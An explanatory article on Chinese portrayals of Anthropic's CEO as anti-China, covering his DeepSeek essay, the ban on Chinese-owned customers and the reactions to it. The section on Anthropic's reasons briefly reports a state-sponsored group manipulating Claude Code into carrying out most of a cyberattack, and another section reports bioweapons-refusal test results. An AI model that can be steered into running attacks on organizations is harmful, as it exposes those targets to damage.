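# Chinese media's portrayal of Dario Amodei as the "most anti-China" AI chief executive

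## The label and where it comes from

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In China he has a reputation as the most anti-China boss in the AI industry. The reputation dates from January 2025, when he published an essay about the Chinese company DeepSeek that called for tighter US export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. It grew stronger in September 2025, when Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate. Programmers and technology writers made most of the complaints at first, but by September 2026 state media and the Foreign Ministry had joined them.

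### Amodei, Anthropic and Claude

Chinese profiles of Amodei emphasize that his first job in AI was at a Chinese company. He had a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and was doing postdoctoral research at Stanford when Baidu, the search-engine company, hired him for its Silicon Valley AI lab in the summer of 2014. The Chinese business and technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) told the story in July 2026 in *异教徒Anthropic，与全世界结仇* (roughly, "Anthropic the heretic makes enemies of the whole world"). Amodei had no training in AI and no papers at the big conferences, but an engineer, Greg Diamos, had come across some code he wrote at Stanford and recommended him. He worked on Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system, and left after little more than a year, while the lab was losing people to infighting.

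Amodei then worked briefly at Google Brain and spent five years at OpenAI, where he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the World Economic Forum's short profile, *Dario Amodei*. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues, who wanted a company that put safety first. In November 2026 Anthropic priced its stock market flotation at $83 a share, which values it at about $1.5 trillion. That figure comes from an unfriendly profile on the Chinese news portal Phoenix, 凤凰网's *Anthropic最大的风险，是阿莫代伊“德不配位”* (2026), whose title means that Anthropic's biggest risk is a leader whose virtue does not match his position.

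Anthropic does not sell Claude in mainland China, and its terms forbid using it there, but Chinese programmers use it anyway because it is very good at writing software. *Claude Code's Future in China?*, an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, quotes the writer Afra Wang, who met a few dozen AI developers in and around Shanghai in January 2026. None of them used a Chinese coding tool, and Claude was the model they mentioned most, though Wang allowed for some confirmation bias. According to a post from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, translated in the same issue, large Chinese companies could not buy Claude officially, so employees got access through personal subscriptions, middlemen or friends abroad, and their managers ignored this or even reimbursed them. The Information, a US technology news site, reported that Anthropic had "quietly flourished in China"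 while businesses worked around its restrictions.

Much of the anger at Amodei comes from people who use his company's product or would like to. A September 2025 post on 网易新闻 (NetEase News) said that Anthropic's attitude to China had always been very unfriendly and that many Chinese projects used Claude, openly or secretly. Even an official warning allowed people to keep using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When China's National Vulnerability Database flagged it over hidden code that identified Chinese users, the database told people to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a clean one.

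### The wording

The blunt form of the label would be 最反华AI公司CEO, "the most anti-China AI company CEO". A search for that exact phrase, in Chinese and in English, found no article that uses it. The phrase may well be in circulation anyway, because the search returned nothing from Huxiu and only English pages from 36Kr, two of the technology sites most likely to have printed it. Several similar phrases certainly are in circulation.

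The closest version of the label applied to Amodei himself dates from the weeks after his DeepSeek essay. *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, an unsigned piece that appears to be the English version of a Chinese commentary, calls him "the most vocal advocate for comprehensive AI export controls against China, bar none." The claim is strong, but it ranks him on only one policy, and a reader could check it.

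A year later, similar labels were being applied to his company. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, written after Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in February 2026, described the company as regarded "in Beijing as the most hawkish AI company." ChinaTalk is an American newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, and the description is its own summary of the mood; it does not quote a Chinese official or editor using those words. In July a Zhihu user called gingercat, in a comment that ChinAI translated, ranked Anthropic as the US company "second most unfriendly to China", behind TikTok. The ranking is at least partly a joke, since a Beijing company created TikTok, but 784 people upvoted it. The TMTPost article of the same month opens by calling Anthropic the AI company that attracts the most hostility (最招黑), but this refers to hostility worldwide, and the article lists the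 US government, the US military and OpenAI among Anthropic's enemies.

The word "anti-China" has a separate history. On September 14, 2026, the People's Daily website carried Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which quoted an expert calling Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". Three days later, the trade site ChinaTechNews summarised that report under the headline *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), replacing "China-targeted" with "anti-China". *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), from the Beijing Daily (北京日报), instead attributed Amodei's proposals to America's "tech right" (科技右翼) and called them a Cold War script.

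In these examples, "most" describes the company or a single policy, and "anti-China" appears without "most". The full label combines the two and applies them to Amodei. It is a fair enough description of many Chinese writers' feelings about him, but it still lacks a source as a quotation.

### What *fanhua* means

"Anti-China" translates the Chinese word *fanhua* (反华). *Fan* means "against", and *hua* can mean the country, its culture or its people. *Huaren* (华人) are ethnic Chinese of any nationality. "Anti-China" in English mostly suggests opposition to a state, while *fanhua* can come closer to "anti-Chinese". English writers also switch between the two terms. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an essay for ChinaTalk, Zhang (2026) writes that Chinese technologists are starting to see nothing but "anti-Chinese ideology" behind the American labs, and a few paragraphs later that political analysts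 in Beijing are hunting for an "anti-China plot".

The difference between opposing China's government and disliking Chinese people matters a good deal in Amodei's case. Wanting to keep chips from a government is a position on foreign policy, and plenty of people hold it without any such dislike. In his January 2025 essay, which argued for export controls, he wrote that he did not see DeepSeek "themselves as adversaries", NBC 5 reported. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives a similar kind of reason for the company's ownership rule, citing laws that can compel companies under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Right or wrong, these arguments concern a state and its powers. Still, the distinction doesn't much help an engineer in Singapore who loses a favourite tool because of who owns her employer.

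Translation can widen the gap between Anthropic's statements and Chinese reports of them. Anthropic's announcement refers to "adversarial nations like China". The NetEase post and the Phoenix profile translate this as 敌对国家, which a Chinese reader may well take as "enemy countries". The NetEase post also makes a rule about corporate control sound like a rule about nationality. It says the rule applies to any firm in which Chinese investors or individuals (人员) hold 50%, but the actual test is whether companies based in a restricted region own more than half.

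Wording also varies in translation from Chinese into English. The early commentary on Amodei seems to exist in two English versions. One describes his "hostility and resentment" towards China and refers to "comprehensive AI export controls". The other, on the cryptocurrency site Coinlive, uses "malice and resentment" and "embargo". Someone who reads only English could get a rather different impression of how angry the Chinese author was, depending on the version.

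### Who is speaking

The strong opinions attributed to "Chinese media" often come from outside contributors. Sites such as 36Kr, Huxiu and TMTPost employ their own writers but also republish outsiders' work. The article about Anthropic the heretic, for example, carries the byline of an outside account, Naojiti (脑极体), and TMTPost tags it as a submission (投稿). The Phoenix profile also came from an account on the portal, Yuan Bianliang (元变量). Neither article can be taken as the view of the site that published it.

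Anyone from a lone programmer to a state broadcaster can run a publication on the messaging app WeChat. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a state-backed account that is linked to the broadcaster CCTV and reads like a blog, opened a long August article on Anthropic by quoting Amodei's forecast that AI could make the world "stunningly beautiful". Two weeks later Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal WeChat blog that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned business outlet Yicai gave him sympathetic coverage, according to Zhang. The coverage made his opinion famous, but it remains his own rather than the outlets' or DeepSeek's. DeepSeek has neither backed the post nor asked him to take it down.

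State media such as Global Times and the Beijing Daily are the best guide to what the authorities are content for people to read. But their articles also appear on commercial portals (Sina ran the Beijing Daily piece), where they look like any other article.

Chinese writers don't all agree about Amodei. ChinaTalk translated two opposing columns from Guancha, a Chinese news and commentary site. Guanxin accused Anthropic of training on data it had scraped without permission and then complaining of theft. Xinzhi Observatory argued that Amodei's real worry was powerful AI in anybody's hands, including the US military's, and that hostility to a particular country had little to do with it. That view comes close to rejecting the label, and Guancha published it during one of the angriest weeks.

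### Three claims in one label

People who call Amodei the most anti-China AI chief executive usually claim that he opposes China, that he does so more than his peers, and that safety is not his real reason. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

Amodei partly concedes that he opposes China. He told CBS News in September 2026 that he has "a hawkish position on China", a remark that Shultz quotes with some scorn in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026). When the Trump administration moved in January 2026 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he told Bloomberg that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). Both remarks show that he wants to hold back Chinese AI, but neither is evidence of ill will towards Chinese people,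 which *fanhua* can also mean.

Whether Amodei takes a harder line on China than his peers depends on whom he is compared with and on which issue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly attacked the export controls, but his company sells the chips they restrict. OpenAI is a fairer comparison. It bars customers in the same countries as Anthropic does, though The Information found that it did not ask customers for identity documents, as Anthropic had begun to. A chief executive might also be strict about chips but relaxed about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or might care most about distillation, which is training one AI model on the outputs of another. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling its models on an industrial scale.

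The claim about motive is the hardest to test. In one of its two versions, the motive is commercial, and Amodei talks about safety and security because the policies he wants would weaken cheaper rivals. Customers pay to use Claude, a closed model, while DeepSeek gives its models away. Amodei has denied the charge. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports him saying that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models. The Phoenix profile handles the question of interests better than most because it is equally suspicious of both sides. It says that Nvidia wants to sell more chips, Anthropic wants its competitors to have fewer, and each can say that its position is good for America.

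The ideological reading is that Amodei is sincere and driven by hostility to China or a belief in American dominance. Zhang encountered the difference between the two readings at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026. She explained to a Chinese attendee that Amodei prefers democracy to authoritarianism, expects AI to multiply national power, and therefore wants democracies to stay ahead. The man asked, "It's this straightforward?", baffled that there was nothing more to it.

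Critics often use both readings at once, though the two are hard to reconcile. If Amodei only wants to hold back a cheap competitor, he has no special quarrel with China and would presumably campaign just as hard against a cheap model from Brazil.

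## The January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and the Chinese replies

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Lovely's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies* reports that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on important tests and was about 27 times cheaper. On January 27 Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value, and two days later Amodei published his essay. He had called for tighter export controls a few weeks earlier, and he wanted to show that DeepSeek's success was no reason to drop them.

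### Falling costs and DeepSeek's two models

Amodei begins *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* with the economics of training. Spending more produces a better model. In his hypothetical example, $1 million buys a model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, $10 million buys 40% and $100 million buys 60%. The price of each level keeps falling as engineers find better methods and chips improve, so a method that doubles efficiency would cut the price of the 40% model to $5 million. Companies put the savings into training smarter models, because those are worth so much to them, and they keep buying as many chips as they can afford.

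Much of the essay depends on Amodei's argument that efficiency makes each chip more useful, so the country with the most chips gains the most from it. Many people took DeepSeek's efficiency to mean that chips mattered less than before.

He thought DeepSeek's real innovation was V3, the model underneath R1. V3 had come out a month before R1 and received much less attention. He praised its engineering, especially its handling of the key-value cache (a model's working memory of text it has already processed) and its "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. He wrote that V3 came close to the best US models on some tasks, but that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still much better at others, such as real-world coding.

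Amodei found R1 less interesting than V3. DeepSeek had trained V3 further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the right answer, and in his view had essentially reproduced o1. The technique was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could briefly afford to make a good reasoning model. He expected that to end once everyone was spending hundreds of millions.

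### A worked example

Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had nearly matched US models seven to ten months older for much less money, which he called "on-trend at best". As an illustration, suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to train (he said only that it cost a few tens of millions) and costs fall fourfold a year. Matching it after *t* months would then cost $30 million divided by 4 to the power *t*/12, or $13.4 million after seven months and $9.4 million after ten.

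DeepSeek reported about $6 million, which is below the range the trend predicts. But Amodei also judged V3 to be weaker than the US models, by a factor of roughly two on the cost curve. Halving the range to allow for that gives $4.7–6.7 million, which includes DeepSeek's figure.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the starting cost is $50 million, the range becomes $7.9–11.1 million and DeepSeek beat the trend. If it is $20 million, the range becomes $3.1–4.5 million and DeepSeek fell short. The fourfold rate is also Amodei's guess ("maybe ~4x/year"). His team's 2020 estimate was 1.68 a year, but that counted only better algorithms, and he thought progress had sped up since. At the older rate, the $30 million example gives $9.7–11.1 million, and V3 looks exceptional. To support a faster rate, he points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 at about a tenth of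 the price. That works out to more than sixfold a year, though prices and training costs can move differently.

Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* explains that DeepSeek calculated the $6 million for a single training run as if it had rented the chips, although it had not rented them and had also done other runs. Amodei accepted the number for that run. He compared it with the roughly $1 billion that DeepSeek's reported chips would have cost, and concluded that the company's total spending was not vastly different from that of US labs.

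### Chips and the "unipolar" world

DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips. Amodei could not be certain of the figure, but guessed that it put DeepSeek within a factor of two or three of the big US companies. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several US companies to have that many chips. He doubted that Huawei's chips could compete any time soon, so he thought China's position depended on whether it could get American ones.

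Amodei wrote that if China could get millions of chips, the world would be what he called bipolar, with very powerful AI in both the US and China. He didn't expect the balance to last, because China already had a large industrial base and could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If China couldn't get the chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, and only the US and its allies would have such systems. That lead might become lasting, because AI can eventually help build better AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China, and he wanted the remaining loopholes closed.

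Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek's staff were not adversaries, and that in interviews they came across as "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". His objection was that they answered to an authoritarian government. In a footnote he wrote that the goal was to prevent military dominance, and that China should still have the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life.

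The footnote is hard to reconcile with the main text, where Amodei hopes that America and its allies will gain a "commanding and long-lasting lead" in world affairs. That seems to go well beyond military security. A Chinese engineer could believe that Amodei wished her well and still notice that he planned for her country to come second.

### The "so hostile" article

*Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* calls the essay a "declaration of war" after which many Chinese AI practitioners said publicly that they had lost their basic respect for Amodei. The article's author and Chinese original are unknown. The shorter English version appeared on the Substack of GenAI Assembling, a group that runs AI events around San Francisco, and the longer one on Coinlive credits JinseFinance, a Chinese cryptocurrency news service. GenAI Assembling's team includes a Thomas Luo,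 and The Org's *Thomas Luo* lists someone of that name as co-founder and chief executive of PingWest, a technology outlet that connects Silicon Valley and China. PingWest is therefore a reasonable but unconfirmed guess for the original publisher.

The author attributes the essay to Anthropic's commercial position. The company had no reasoning model, charged the highest prices in the world for its models, and believed in large-scale computing, whereas DeepSeek relied on clever engineering and charged almost the lowest prices. The author argues that a new Claude was probably on the way and customers would compare it with R1, so Amodei had to damage R1's reputation first.

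The longer version on Coinlive adds a second motive, access to Washington. The author argues that safety was Anthropic's selling point and the US government was the customer it most wanted, but the White House had chosen OpenAI and SoftBank for Stargate, its first big AI project. In the author's view, a hard line on China was Amodei's way into the inner circle. With both motives, the article is an early and unusually full version of the commercial-motive reading. That reading had American supporters too. Marcus wrote in *AI Geopolitics debate!*, as soon as the essay came out, that DeepSeek "definitely has him rattled".

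The author also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself. On this account, he used a rumour about 50,000 smuggled chips to argue that V3 must have cost more than $6 million, and then claimed that the export controls were working. But Amodei took the $6 million at face value, and he didn't say that all the chips were smuggled. Following the research firm SemiAnalysis, he described a mix of three kinds:

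| Chip | US rules up to January 2025 | How DeepSeek would have got it, according to Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Banned from its release | Smuggling |
| H800 | Allowed at first, banned in October 2023 | Probably a purchase before the ban |
| H20 | Still allowed | Legal purchase, which he wanted to stop |

A week later he put the H100s at about 10,000, or a fifth of the total. DeepSeek had confirmed none of this, and Nvidia had called DeepSeek's advances "fully export control compliant". Even if the numbers are right, they are consistent with Amodei's position, because he thought the controls were not meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that a smuggler can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion.

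Another of Amodei's own statements, that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies", is harder to reconcile with his claim that export controls were working. If it was true, the controls had hardly held DeepSeek back by January 2025. His evidence for the controls was that DeepSeek would otherwise have had only H100s, which shows that the rules changed which chips it bought. His claim that they could keep China from getting millions of chips was still a forecast.

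The complaint that he undersold R1 is stronger. Amodei never mentions R1-Zero, an experimental version DeepSeek had also released, which learned to reason without first studying human-written examples. One commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* found the omission strange and quoted the team behind the Arc Prize, an AI reasoning contest, who thought R1-Zero was significantly more important than R1. Amodei also doesn't mention that anyone could download DeepSeek's models.

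The article correctly predicted that Anthropic would build reasoning into its next main Claude model instead of selling a separate one. On February 24, less than four weeks after the essay, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could either answer at once or reason at length first. Anthropic left the price unchanged. The longer version of the article also wrongly predicted that the method would be very different from the written-out reasoning of o1 and R1.

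Anthropic did have a product coming that customers would compare with R1, so Amodei had a reason to play R1 down. That might explain the essay's timing and grudging tone, but it can't explain his support for export controls, which he had argued for in the Wall Street Journal on January 6, before R1 was released. The author concedes that "he has always been like this". The Washington motive is harder to rule out, because a company that wants government contracts would have had that motive before R1 too.

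### Milder replies from engineers

Users of a Chinese programmers' forum argued about Amodei's motive in a thread about the essay. One called him the most *fanhua* of all AI company chief executives, bar none, using the characters 繁华 ("bustling"), which sound almost the same as the word for "anti-China". The comment is very close to the "most anti-China" label, but it came from an anonymous user, not a media outlet. Another commenter thought Amodei was reacting to DeepSeek hurting his interests, and that being anti-China had nothing to do with it.

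Chinese AI professionals were often calmer. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collects reactions from WeChat groups of leading Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors. Many thought that Amodei wasn't entirely wrong, but that he had left out important facts and that the essay was small-minded. "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter", one wrote. Another said that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI all wanted restrictions on Chinese AI.

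An unnamed engineer wrote a full rebuttal that circulated widely, though Amodei could have agreed with most of what it said about DeepSeek. The engineer argued that DeepSeek's success was no miracle and that any team with enough money and skill could have matched it in 2024 or 2025 by following the same falling costs. In his view, DeepSeek had pushed known techniques to their limits without inventing a new kind of AI.

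They disagreed about what export controls can do. The engineer accepted that losing access to the best chips would delay some Chinese breakthroughs. But he thought nuclear weapons were a poor comparison for AI, and compared it instead to energy or cloud computing, industries that spread as many countries build the infrastructure. He expected Chinese teams to find other hardware and other sources of supply, so the technology would still arrive, though by a different route and at a different pace.

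Amodei could partly accept that too. In the ChinaTalk interview a week later, he said that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but called this "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. A delay is enough for his case if a few years' lead at the right moment can become permanent. If AI has no such moment, a delay achieves little and the engineer is right. The rebuttal mentions that AI might speed up its own development, but doesn't explain why this wouldn't give the leader a lasting advantage.

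### The ChinaTalk interview

Schneider (2025) published his interview with Amodei in *ChinaTalk* on February 5. He asked what Amodei would say to Chinese students in the West who wondered why they should work for him. Amodei replied that his concern was authoritarian government, that the dispute was not between Chinese and American people, and that he had "no beef" with talented researchers anywhere. He said his view would be "completely different" if China had taken a more liberal path over the previous 10 or 15 years.

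This is a direct denial of *fanhua* in its ethnic sense. But he didn't always keep to the distinction when he spoke. Earlier in the same interview, he said he didn't want a very powerful model "given to the Chinese", presumably meaning the Chinese state.

He also gave Schneider a reason for export controls that the essay doesn't include. If the US and China are almost level, neither can slow down to make its systems safe without falling behind. If the US had a two-year lead, American companies could perhaps use six months of it to work on safety. A law can make all the American companies take the same precautions, but no law binds both countries. He admitted that the plan might be futile. It also relies on American companies to use the time for safety, which export controls don't guarantee.

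Amodei called DeepSeek's staff talented engineers, hoped they would come to work in the US, and said he would be happy for them to copy Anthropic's safety methods. But he also said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other in Anthropic's tests for information about biological weapons, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He didn't think current models were dangerous in this way yet. TMTPost put the criticism in its headline, *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025).

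Later figures make the contrast with Claude look less stark. According to written answers, apparently from Anthropic, that U.S. Congress (2025) published after a June hearing, an updated R1 refused 4 of 24 worrying questions about biological weapons. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, only about half.

Schneider also raised the charge of hypocrisy that opens the "so hostile" article. In October 2024 Amodei had published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about AI curing diseases and reducing poverty, and now he wanted to keep chips from a country with a sixth of the world's people. Amodei answered that the two essays reflected the same worldview and that the earlier one had called for locking down the supply chain. He said China could have the benefits without the chips if American companies rented it access to their models for work on cancer drugs or cleaner energy and blocked questions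 about weapons. "That should happen," he told Schneider. Anthropic's terms did not allow customers in mainland China to use Claude at all, and Schneider didn't ask him about that.

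## The September 2025 ban on Chinese-owned customers

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would stop serving companies under Chinese control, wherever they operated. Companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already had no access to its commercial services, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. But a Chinese company could open a subsidiary in a permitted country and buy Claude there, and the Financial Times had noticed a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore. The new rule took effect immediately and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, also applied to customers who reached Claude through a cloud provider.

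### How the ownership rule works

The rule excludes any company controlled through its ownership from a place where Anthropic doesn't offer its products. A company is automatically excluded if companies headquartered in such places own more than 50% of it, directly or indirectly. The answers below are for an imaginary firm in Singapore, and some are inferences from the rule's wording because Anthropic gave no worked examples.

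| Who owns the Singapore firm | Can it use Claude? |
|---|---|
| A Beijing company owns 60% | No |
| A Beijing company owns 40% and has no special powers | Yes |
| A Beijing company owns 40% but appoints most of the board | Probably not |
| Two Beijing companies own 30% each | Probably not |
| A Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the firm | Probably not |
| A Chinese citizen living in Singapore owns all of it | Probably yes |

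In the holding-company case, the Beijing company's indirect stake in the firm is only 36%, the product of the two stakes. But it controls the holding company, which controls the firm, so the general control test should still apply. The last case matters most for the charge of *fanhua* (being anti-China), because the rule as written doesn't depend on anyone's nationality.

### Anthropic's reasons

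Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary's staff would find it hard to refuse, even if they worked abroad and did not want to help. It feared that such companies could use Claude to build products that ended up serving the Chinese military, or distill Claude to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the US and allied countries.

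The legal argument explains why Anthropic looked at ownership as well as location, since a company based in Singapore can still answer to a parent in Beijing. The argument is also very broad, applying equally to a games studio and a military supplier. Anthropic cited no case of a subsidiary passing on anything it had made with Claude.

In December 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, described a cyberattack on about 30 organizations in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had manipulated Claude Code into doing 80–90% of the tactical work. This is decent evidence that the Chinese state wants to use Claude against foreign targets, but weaker evidence for the ownership rule, because spies don't usually register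 as Chinese-owned companies.

The worry about competition is partly commercial. Chhabra wrote openly that American AI should not help Chinese platforms and applications "build global market share". One of the first products the rule affected was Trae, a programming tool that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs from Singapore. Trae removed Claude immediately, according to Chang and Hsiao in *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models*. Anthropic sells its own programming tool, so the rule also denied its best technology to a competitor.

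### What the rule cost

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and that some of the business would probably go to competitors. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $5 billion in August, so a loss of $100–300 million would have been about 2–6%. The company could afford the loss, having announced that same week that it had raised $13 billion.

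The lost revenue is evidence against the simplest commercial explanation, that Anthropic does whatever brings in the most money now. Chhabra told the senators that Anthropic had put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest". But the company may still have had a longer-term commercial motive, giving up a few percent of its revenue to make its models harder to copy and to earn goodwill in Washington.

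Chhabra also asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI models across the whole industry. Such a law would cost Anthropic little, because it had already given up those customers, and would take them away from OpenAI and Google. The request could therefore be self-interested, but a company that sincerely believed in the danger would ask for the same law, because one seller's ban achieves little if the customers can buy something similar elsewhere.

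### Reactions in China

Chinese programmers quickly noticed the words "adversarial nations". The NetEase post, published on the morning of the announcement, called the rule another escalation in the AI confrontation between China and the US. It warned the makers of China's popular AI agents, many of which depended on foreign models, that they now had to plan for politics as well as technology.

A user called Neoth went further in a thread that qrcoderlwq (2025) started on the programmers' forum V2EX. Neoth argued that once Anthropic had called China an adversary, it might feel free to steal Chinese users' secrets, plant backdoors or secretly give them a stupider model, and that American law would not stop it. Neoth had no evidence for this, but the fear probably seemed more reasonable in 2026, when Chinese users learned of the hidden code in Claude Code.

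Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had already used the phrase in testimony to Congress that June, when he referred to AI from "foreign adversarial nations including China" (Clark, 2025). It also resembles the US government's term "foreign adversary", which officially covers China, so an American lawyer might hardly notice it. In September, however, Anthropic was addressing its customers, some of whom were Chinese, rather than Congress.

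Other writers offered practical advice. Data STUDIO's *Claude Completely Banned for Chinese Companies* urged companies to adopt Chinese models, and DataFunSummit's *Claude’s Exit from China* discussed the weaknesses and other features of candidates such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Zhipu's GLM-4.5. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had a migration kit ready for Claude users within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*.

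State media took up the ban on September 13, when Science and Technology Daily, an official newspaper, used it to launch "Clear Voice", a column meant to correct misconceptions about international cooperation in science. *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry* (Liang and Hu, 2025) called the announcement ideologically charged and argued that the ban would fail. Liang and Hu expected it to encourage Chinese companies to develop their own models, as they thought the chip restrictions had encouraged Chinese chipmaking. They also argued that Anthropic would lose both revenue and the experience of serving China's many industries, which would have helped it improve its model.

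The first prediction had support outside the state press. A month later, KrASIA's *Anthropic's China ban seen as low impact* (2025) reported that analysts expected the ban to have little effect on Chinese AI development. But Anthropic had never relied on the ban to hold back Chinese AI. Chhabra told the Senate that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important factor the US could control.

The prediction about Anthropic's losses looks worse. The company was worth $183 billion when it announced the rule and roughly eight times as much when it went public in November 2026. It evidently didn't need Chinese customers to grow, though it might have grown faster with them.

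Liang and Hu also overstated their case in two places. They wrote that Anthropic was "falsely accusing" foreign companies of using American technology to serve their militaries, but Anthropic had written that the companies "could" do so. As evidence that China could manage without Claude, they cited a ranking in which Chinese open models beat similar ones from Google and Meta, which doesn't show that the Chinese models were as good as Claude at programming. The Shanghai developers Afra Wang met four months later still preferred Claude.

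### Yao Shunyu's departure

The best-known objection came from Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Claude at Anthropic for less than a year and left for Google DeepMind in September 2025. (Another researcher whose name is spelled the same way left OpenAI for Tencent.) In a blog post that the South China Morning Post reported on in October, he attributed about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-China statements", especially its description of China as an adversarial nation. He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with that description too. He did not disclose most of his other reasons because they involved internal information.

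Yao's post is unusually good evidence of how the wording sounded to a Chinese person who knew the company well. He wrote "anti-China" himself, in English, so the phrase wasn't made harsher in translation. But he applied it to the company's statements, not to Amodei personally, and he didn't accuse his colleagues of disliking Chinese people. By his own estimate, other reasons accounted for more than half of his decision.

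### Enforcement in 2026

Anthropic began asking some customers for a government identity document and a photograph of themselves in 2026. The Information spoke to a co-founder of a Beijing startup who lost access to Claude Code the same week, although he didn't know whether the new checks were the cause. He switched to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. This fits the executive's expectation that competitors would gain, but it may not be what Liang and Hu expected, since he replaced one American product with another.

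Large Chinese companies kept using Claude too. In July the Financial Times found that ByteDance and the payments company Ant could still access it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. This reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law. Anthropic responded by improving its detection and closing more accounts.

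Anthropic's updated usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but Russian media reported that the company was about to cut off employees of Russian firms abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that this rule dated from the year before. The rule applies to Russian companies as well, although China is the only country Anthropic named when announcing it.

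EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that some Chinese users said Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. Closing accounts because of the passport alone would go beyond Anthropic's written rule and make the charge of *fanhua* in the ethnic sense much harder to dismiss. These conflicting reports don't establish that Anthropic did this. An identity check can follow a login from an unsupported region, so location may explain the closures.

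### Anthropic and its competitors

Chhabra told the Senate that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no other frontier AI company had a comparable rule. Anthropic repeated the claim in July 2026, and its main competitors confirmed much of it that month. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI and Google told the Financial Times they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal.

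OpenAI defended them by saying, "We don’t think nationality alone should decide access." It preferred to watch for misuse, and in June it had suspended users linked to Alibaba whom it suspected of distillation. Google also forbids distillation but sells its AI tools in Singapore and Hong Kong. Meta had gone furthest in the other direction by making its Llama models open-weight, which made them available to Chinese companies too.

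Anthropic was not the first to cut off Chinese customers, though its ban was new in applying to companies' owners as well as their locations. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that they would lose access to its API, the interface through which programs use its models, on July 9. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overlooked this when it called Anthropic's rule the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* lists Iran, Russia and North Korea among the other countries affected by OpenAI's change. No government had ordered it, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools* reported that Chinese companies responded by encouraging developers to switch to their own products, much as they did a year later after Anthropic's ban.

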